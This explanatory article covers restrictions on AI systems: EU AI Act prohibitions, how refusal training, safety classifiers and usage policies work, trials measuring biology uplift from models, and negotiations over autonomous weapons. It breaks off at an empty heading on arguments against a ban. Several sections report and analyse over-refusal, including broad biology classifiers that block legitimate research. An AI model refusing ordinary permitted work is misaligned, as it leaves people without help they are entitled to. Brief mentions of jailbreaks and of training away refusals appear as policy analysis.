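# Restrictions on AI systems: autonomous weapons bans and limits on what language models answer

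## What a restriction on an AI system is and where it can be placed

A restriction on an AI system is any rule or technical measure that stops people from using the system for a stated purpose, or stops the system from helping with it. Governments write restrictions into law, AI companies build them into products, and campaigners press both for more. Some restrictions are narrow, such as a ban on software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Others would stop companies from building a whole class of system.

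One of the best-known proposals is a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, offers a possible wording that would ban deploying or using weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Meaningful human control roughly means that a person understands each use of force and can decide on it. Governments disagree about exactly what this requires, and their talks have not yet produced a treaty.

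Suppose a biology student asks Claude Fable 5.2, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, how a certain virus gets into human cells. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An automated check may flag the question as virology. If it does, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, takes over, and the student sees a notice about the switch, which is called a fallback. Opus has its own safety systems, so the student may still get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks are meant to catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, including ones on toxicology and drug design. Dual-use means useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Anthropic set these restrictions without a vote by any legislature.

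### How a language model comes to refuse

A refusal is a response in which the system declines to help. Several different mechanisms can produce a refusal, and the results look similar to the user.

One place to put a restriction is in a language model's training. The model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and it learns to do this from an enormous body of writing. After this stage, it will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. The developer then trains it further on sample requests with good responses, and some of the samples pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal. After enough of this training, the model also declines similar requests that weren't in the samples. It contains no readable list of banned questions, which is partly why it is hard to predict whether it will refuse a borderline request. The developer can also remove dangerous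 material from the original text so that the model learns less of it.

A safety classifier is a smaller automated system, separate from the main model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as falling in a restricted area, even if the main model would have answered. Anthropic's classifiers check everything a Fable model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The company describes these safeguards as "intentionally broad". This breadth creates a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier is designed to block so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

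A supplier can also restrict a model through its usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model. The policy does not block anything by itself, so a customer who breaks it may well get an answer and only later lose the account. But it covers conduct that no filter can observe, such as what someone goes on to do with a harmless-looking answer.

### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction on a use forbids people from doing something with an AI system, whatever the system can do. Examples are the proposed weapons ban and the principle that no AI system should have authority to launch nuclear weapons. A restriction on an answer limits what the system will produce, as with the virology question.

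A restriction on access depends on who the user is. Under verified access, for example, the supplier loosens limits for users whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. People doing defensive security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program when the safeguards on its Opus models interfere with their work. Finally, a restriction on building forbids making a given system.

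These kinds of restriction overlap in practice. The supplier of a general-purpose model mostly sees text and has to guess the user's purpose, so it tends to implement a ban on a use as a limit on answers. That limit applies to everyone who types similar words, whatever their purpose.

### Where a restriction can sit

The same aim can be pursued through a treaty or through a few lines of a classifier's settings. Where a restriction is placed determines who controls it, who can verify it and how quickly it can change. The speeds below are approximate.

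| Place | Who decides | Who can check | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join | Other states, and inspectors if the treaty provides for them | Years, sometimes decades |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Months to years |
| Export control | A government's trade or security officials | Licensing and customs officers | Weeks to months |
| Contract | Supplier and customer | Mostly those two; outsiders seldom see the terms | At signing or renewal, or whenever both agree |
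| Training data | The developer | The developer, and outsiders it lets in | Months, since it means training a model again |
| Model training | The developer | Anyone who can put test questions to the model | Weeks, with a new version |
| Classifier | The company running the model | Anyone, by testing; only the company sees all the traffic | Hours to days |
| Account checks | The company running the model | The company, and auditors it admits | Days |

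Treaties are slow, but they can include inspections. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The campaign wants a similar system for AI, with a treaty, national laws to carry it out, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

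At the other end of the table, Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 for its own apps and platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A company can tighten this kind of limit quickly when a new danger appears, but it can loosen the limit just as easily, without any outsider's agreement. A contract is a little harder to change. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, and the dispute became public because both parties had to agree on the wording.

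Where a restriction is placed also determines whom it affects. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Classifiers and account checks normally run on the supplier's servers, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out. The effects of the developer's choices about data and training remain in the downloaded model, though a skilled user can train away some of its refusals.

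### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most developed example of a statutory ban on uses. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and the original version, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people, by subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
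- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
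- live remote biometric identification (typically face recognition) in public places for law enforcement.

Most of these bans carry a qualifier that narrows them considerably. Crime prediction, for instance, stays lawful where it supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. Live identification has the most detailed exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop at once and delete everything they gathered. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so Article 5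 does not restrict autonomous weapons.

Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the law. Whether a given product is in breach is often less clear. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

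The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

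Almost any good image generator could make such pictures, so the regulation splits responsibility between users and providers. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to make the material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Providers therefore apply the ban through the lower rows of the table and can choose which of them to use.

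For the new prohibitions, consent and safeguards decide whether the ban applies, which seems hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that no consent or documentation can make a prohibited practice lawful. The text also exempts cartoonish depictions, edits that expose nothing further, and people who test a system's defences against producing abuse material.

The change was quick for legislation. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rule applies about nine months after the Council's text, and it helped that the ban was added to a bill already in progress.

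### Proposals to halt development

Some people want to restrict the development of AI systems. More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the red lines call when it appeared on 22 September 2025, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). It asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026 and leaves the exact lines to negotiators. Most of its examples concern use or deployment, but two would forbid development, one of systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, the other of systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement demanding a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that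 developers can keep it safe and under control and the public clearly supports building it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the ban futile and potentially dangerous. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is based on a California statute on unfair business practices, and much of its argument consists of the companies' own warnings, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Florida has asked a court for a narrower order, which would bar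 OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### Four questions to ask of any restriction

The case for a restriction should name the harmful event it is meant to prevent and explain how the AI system makes that event more likely. Uplift is the usual term for how much the system raises a person's chance of doing something beyond what other available tools allow. Blocking a chatbot from giving a student facts about a virus prevents very little harm if a library book contains the same facts, but a block may prevent a good deal if the chatbot can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

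Restrictions work best on people who were already inclined to follow them. A determined user will look for a jailbreak, which is any way of getting a restricted answer despite the safeguards, or will download an open-weight model instead. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state can avoid its restrictions even more simply by staying out, as the largest military powers did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

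A restriction can block legitimate use. Blocking a request that should have gone through is an over-refusal, and answering one that the system should have refused is an under-refusal. With a given classifier, a supplier can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic acknowledges fairly openly that its restrictions affect legitimate use, and it does not currently recommend its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

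Under-refusals are much harder to notice than over-refusals. People complain when a model refuses a request it should have answered, but someone who has just obtained a dangerous answer has no reason to report it.

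## Checking whether the model adds to the danger

Uplift justifies a limit on answers, however alarming or dull the topic sounds. Explaining how smallpox kills may provide no uplift, while explaining why the cells in a laboratory dish keep dying may provide a lot.

### Estimating the harm a restriction avoids

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

harm avoided = attempts × fall in success probability × harm per success × share of attackers who cannot switch to another source

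Attempts is the number of people or groups who try to cause the harm in a given year and would use the model if they could. The fall in success probability is their chance of succeeding with the model's full help minus their chance without it. Harm per success can be measured in deaths or money, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. The last factor is the fraction of attackers who have no comparable alternative once blocked. It excludes anyone who can use an open-weight model instead or get past the block with a jailbreak.

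Substitutes are easy to count twice. If "without it" means "with a rival company's model", the uplift figure already accounts for switching to that rival, so the last factor should exclude that rival.

Here are two worked cases. Every number in the table is invented.

| | Engineered outbreak | Household poison |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 4 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success with the model | 1.5% | 22% |
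| Chance of success without it | 1% | 20% |
| Deaths per success | 50,000 | 1 |
| Share who cannot switch | 40% | 5% |
| Deaths avoided per year | 400 | 1 |

The restriction saves far fewer lives in the poison case than in the outbreak case, even though the poison case has 250 times as many attempts and four times the fall in success probability. Doubling any factor doubles the number of lives saved, but harm per success has the largest effect because it ranges over several orders of magnitude. The restriction would save four lives a year if the outbreak killed 500 people and 40,000 if it killed 5 million.

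If the model adds nothing to the probability of success, restricting it saves nobody, however bad the outbreak would be. Experiments are poor at distinguishing no increase from a small one. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5%.

The estimate also leaves out what the restriction costs legitimate users. A designer has to set that against the lives saved.

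### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people and not to others, then comparing how well they do. Early trials mostly used written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biology experts and 50 students and found no statistically significant benefit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic later gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

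A good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people from the Boston area in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

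All participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They then received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

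The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

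That is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but nearly everyone failed. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results, by contrast, favor the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74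 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result was in, so it deserves less weight, but it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to give novices a very large benefit.

Growing cells, where the trial found the clearest uplift, is also among the most ordinary kinds of laboratory work. A filter based on alarming words would let questions about it through, and a filter that blocked those questions would obstruct many students and researchers.

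In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and chat logs to check a popular reading of the trial, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get only by practice and can't get from text. They looked at a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right fragments from a list. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as getting this right. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had worked with both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, against 21% on the original count.

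So bad advice caused much of the trouble. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new laboratory trial with these models could show more uplift, but as of November 2026 they were still discussing one as something for the future.

Novices do gain a lot from models on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants worked on such tasks for up to 13 hours, and those with access to several mid-2025 models did significantly better on nearly all of them. The main result was a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. A sceptical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the accuracy rates as 5% without models and 17% with them, so even the assisted novices were wrong most of the time.

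### What experts find before a release

Trials of this kind take too long to guide a product launch, so developers rely mainly on assessments that take days or weeks. An evaluator tests the new model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and specialists then spend some hours trying to get dangerous help from it.

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, describes one such assessment of an OpenAI model that went to selected organisations in June 2026. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for the tests. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge benchmarks. On one, whose questions only a handful of specialists in the world can answer, it scored 68%, about nine points more than its predecessor. SecureBio's own biologists also questioned a variant with no trained refusals and concluded that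 it provided "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though a person still had to supply judgement and perspective.

This finding is some evidence, since the biologists would recognize useful help. But there was no comparison group, such as biologists using a search engine instead of the model, and the published summary has no figure that could go into the estimate above.

In SecureBio's evaluation of the earlier GPT-5.5, three biologists spent about 22 hours with the model and found that it tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical detail. They thought this probably limited how much it could help novices, but that experienced people could still benefit from its help with spotting bottlenecks and choosing a research direction, because they can work out the practical detail themselves.

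Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) went further and said that the company's own model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. It also pointed to attackers quite different from the undergraduate in the Boston laboratory, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

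### How Anthropic applies its two biology thresholds

Some companies act on such assessments by setting thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons. These definitions come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted customers. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.

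Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds in September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as the Fable models.

In November the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which experts worked with the model on difficult scenarios. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report has scored above 3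 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how novel its ideas were. The case for placing the model below CB-2 rests largely on this poor judgement.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, observed that most of Anthropic's determination depended on the model failing to show good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in tests with people. Those tests are slow and rely on graders' opinions. The estimated time saved doubled between two models released about two months apart, which makes the lack of a published number for the threshold slightly worrying.

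Developers can also tighten limits before a model reaches a threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged the model to be below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then launched Fable 5 with the strictest limits so far, blocking almost all biology questions, even though CB-2 had not been reached.

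### Why the evidence disagrees

The novice trial and the expert assessments seem to contradict each other, but they mostly measure different things.

Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong, whereas an expert notices the error and asks a better question. In the Boston trial, the people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Experts are therefore likely to get more out of the same system. They are also much rarer than novices and more likely to succeed without help, so the estimate for experts has fewer attempts and a higher starting chance of success. Studies of experts usually measure time saved, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a saving of 15 working days into a probability of building a weapon.

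Answering questions is also easier to test than laboratory work, and apparently easier for the models. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. The people in the Boston trial could use o3, but both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In September 2026, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the lab. Benchmarks are becoming more like real lab work, though. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the images in scientific papers tend to be cleaner than what a laboratory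 produces.

The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. One of the trial's organisers reports in METR's account that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The organiser proposes a new trial roughly every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. Until someone repeats the experiment, the best-controlled evidence will be about models that few people now use, while the evidence on current models comes from small exercises without control groups.

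Designers still have a fairly good case for limiting help that substitutes for scarce expertise, though that case depends heavily on expert opinion. They have little reason to withhold textbook biology from beginners, because it is already on the internet and even unrestricted models were not shown to get beginners to the end of the process.

### Restricting before the proof is in

The precautionary reply is that waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the release of a pathogen is irreversible, while a company can loosen a filter within days. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025 when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model would help people with basic scientific training build a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule that out. With Fable 5, Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad block was to delay the model for everyone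 by weeks or months.

Safeguards also take a long time to build. METR argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because practice with real customers reduces the number of harmless requests the safeguards block. A company can have a safeguard ready without applying it at full strength. METR accepts that a company might tolerate somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely and it can still tighten the limits later. It can't tighten the limits on a model that people have already downloaded.

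The precautionary argument may have no limit. If the invented outbreak would kill 5 million people, a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.005% would justify the same restriction as before, with 400 lives saved a year. A trial able to detect so small a change would need nearly 50 million people in each group. So if the imagined harm is large enough, no experiment could show that the restriction is unnecessary.

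Precaution can also be a reason not to block research, since the work might have led to a vaccine or a drug, and even a small chance of that is worth a lot. Anthropic calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and says in the same announcement that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Counting remote possibilities only when they favour blocking will produce too much blocking.

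Precaution is a much stronger reason for a temporary limit than for a permanent one. It is most convincing when a model is new, specialists have found that it gives real help to skilled people, and nobody has had time for a proper trial. A developer can keep a temporary limit from becoming permanent by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to loosen the limit and when it will review the decision.

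Doing so requires an agreed link between a trial result and the danger in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one attempt. Its forecasters estimated that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Boston trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

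## Deciding which autonomous weapons to ban

Anyone drafting a ban on autonomous weapons will find it hard to choose which ones to include. Armies have for decades used some weapons that pick their own targets, and few governments would give all of them up.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have done most of the drafting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The definition in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage" (attack) a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

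An earlier version of the definition had only "select and engage", without "identify", and the choice of verbs was one of the most debated issues in a week of talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding "identify" can narrow the definition, since a weapon must then do three things to qualify. A mine that goes off under anything heavy enough could be excluded, because it attacks without identifying anything. For the 2026 talks, the chair restored "identify" but limited the narrowing by adding a clause under which a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

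The group finished its work on 4 September 2026. In an unofficial United Nations transcript from the end of the talks, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. Some states had proposed wording based on a system's purpose or main function, but the group did not adopt it. The chair also said that a weapon selects its own target when the people planning an attack name only a category, such as tanks, and leave the weapon to find some, but not when they pick out a particular formation of vehicles themselves.

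Applied to some familiar weapons, this gives roughly the following results.

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the weapon decides | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Nothing; it reacts to a trigger | Doubtful |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | When to switch it on and what counts as a threat | Which incoming objects to shoot down | Yes |
| Loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to strike | The area and type of target, or the exact target on video | In automatic mode, which object to strike | Yes, if it has an automatic mode, even one that operators seldom use |
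| Drone that loses its radio link after the operator has marked a tank | Which tank to attack | How to keep following that tank | Probably not |
| The same drone, if it can look for a different tank | The type of target | Which tank to attack | Yes |

A software update could therefore bring an existing drone under the definition without any visible change. The definition also covers missile defences for ships and cities, and hardly anyone proposes to scrap those defences. It would be very hard to win support for a simple ban on everything the definition covers.

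### Prohibiting some weapons and limiting the rest

The usual answer is a two-tier rule that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The expert group's 2023 report already took a similar approach. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the report ruled out deploying systems that cannot comply with international law and asked states to limit the targets, duration and scope of operations for autonomous weapons in general.

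The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, wants stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. It also supports a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, or that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words as that last category.

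The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC finds it difficult to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing these soldiers. It also expects such weapons to spread. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and criminals or armed groups might acquire them.

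The ICRC wants to limit the remaining weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use or location, which can change. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it regains its protection when it returns to its ordinary route. An autonomous weapon launched while it was carrying troops might still attack it after that.

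The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is closer to an approval procedure than a ban. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt.

| | ICRC proposal, August 2026 | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
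|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Same as the expert group | Those that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening | Those that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention; mines are excluded |
| Unpredictable effects | Use banned | Use banned | No separate ban; tests must show that the weapon works as expected |
| Attacks on people | Development and use banned | No special ban | No special ban |
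| Permitted objects | Only those military by nature | "Military objects" | No special limit |
| Area and duration | Limits, without fixed figures | Limits, without fixed figures | Must match what the commander and operator intend |
| Human role | Judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Legal force | None yet; meant for a treaty | None | Binds the US military, whose leaders can amend it |

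Most of the prohibitions in the December draft repeat existing law, which forbids states to use inherently indiscriminate weapons. The two additions that the ICRC wants would change what armies may do, and both have met resistance. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction on permitted objects, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. Austria complained that a few delegations then introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus. The report now goes to the treaty's members, who decide whether to negotiate binding rules.

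To see how the limits on weapons that stay legal would work, suppose a commander allows a drone to attack up to four mobile radars within 10 kilometres of a given point during the next 90 minutes. The short duration matters because the commander's knowledge of who is in the area goes out of date. The small area makes that knowledge easier to gather. The cap on attacks limits the damage if the drone's recognition software mistakes other objects for radars. The reference to the number of engagements had also disappeared from the negotiating text by the final session, apparently because someone working on the text thought it redundant. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back.

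### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want every weapon to stay under meaningful human control. If this requires a person to decide on each use of force, it rules out automatic missile defence. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Singapore's objection to a proposed edit under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. Singapore argued that nobody has time to intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away.

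The ICRC replied to this kind of worry that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. A naval officer who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes has a good deal of this kind of control, even without a radio link, while an operator with a stop button and video from 50 drones over a city may have very little.

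Israel objected to the word order in "human judgment and control". Its delegate said the phrase could suggest that someone must supervise the system continuously, whereas people may also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan its mission and activate it. Israel and the United Kingdom preferred "control and human judgment". Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" might reduce their role to a remote or procedural one.

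The dispute continued after the group agreed on the wording. The United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A drafter who wants the phrase to have any effect therefore has to add conditions that someone can check. The December draft had several such conditions: commanders would have to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, the weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and people would have to be able to switch it off in time or rely on it to disable itself.

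### Arguments for a ban

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, and supporters of a ban doubt that machines can do this reliably. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Opponents reply that people also make terrible mistakes, especially when tired or frightened. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

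In the available figures, Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an Argentine university's copy of a Military Times article, gives these numbers, which come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Newer software is probably better, but recognising a truck is much easier than recognising surrender. The figures therefore fit fairly well with the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and be more tolerant of those that target warships.

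The law also requires proportionality: the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor can measure that advantage, because it depends on the commander's plans. Canada has replied that people can make the judgement before an attack as well as during it. An earlier judgement still holds if circumstances stay roughly as the commander expected, which is more likely over 20 minutes at sea than over a day in a town. The difficulty of judging proportionality is therefore a better argument for strict limits on where and how long a weapon can operate than for a complete ban.

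Panama told the expert group that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This helps more with holding a state responsible for its forces than with convicting an individual, because a prosecutor usually has to show that a particular person intended the crime or knowingly ran the risk, and a commander may honestly have expected the weapon to work.

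Some people object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, arguing that no one should die because a sensor matched a pattern, without any human having considered that person's life. Critics of this argument reply that an artillery crew doesn't consider its victims one by one either, and that a victim might prefer a careful machine to a careless soldier. No experiment could settle this disagreement. The dignity argument applies to attacks on people and has little bearing on a missile that destroys an empty radar, but it is one of the few reasons for a ban that would still apply if the weapons were perfectly accurate.

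Autonomous weapons also don't each need a trained operator, so a small group could launch an attack that once took an army. A treaty would not bind that group, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles from which the group could get such weapons. The ICRC bases its warning about misuse on experience with other weapons, which is relevant but indirect evidence.

Speed creates a separate danger between states. If both sides' weapons react to each other within seconds, a clash could escalate before any leader hears about it. Defenders of autonomy answer that fast systems can be limited to shooting down incoming missiles. Much of this is conjecture, because two large autonomous forces have hardly ever faced each other. Designers can still take the simple precaution of limiting how many attacks a system may make before a person must restart it.

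### Arguments against a ban

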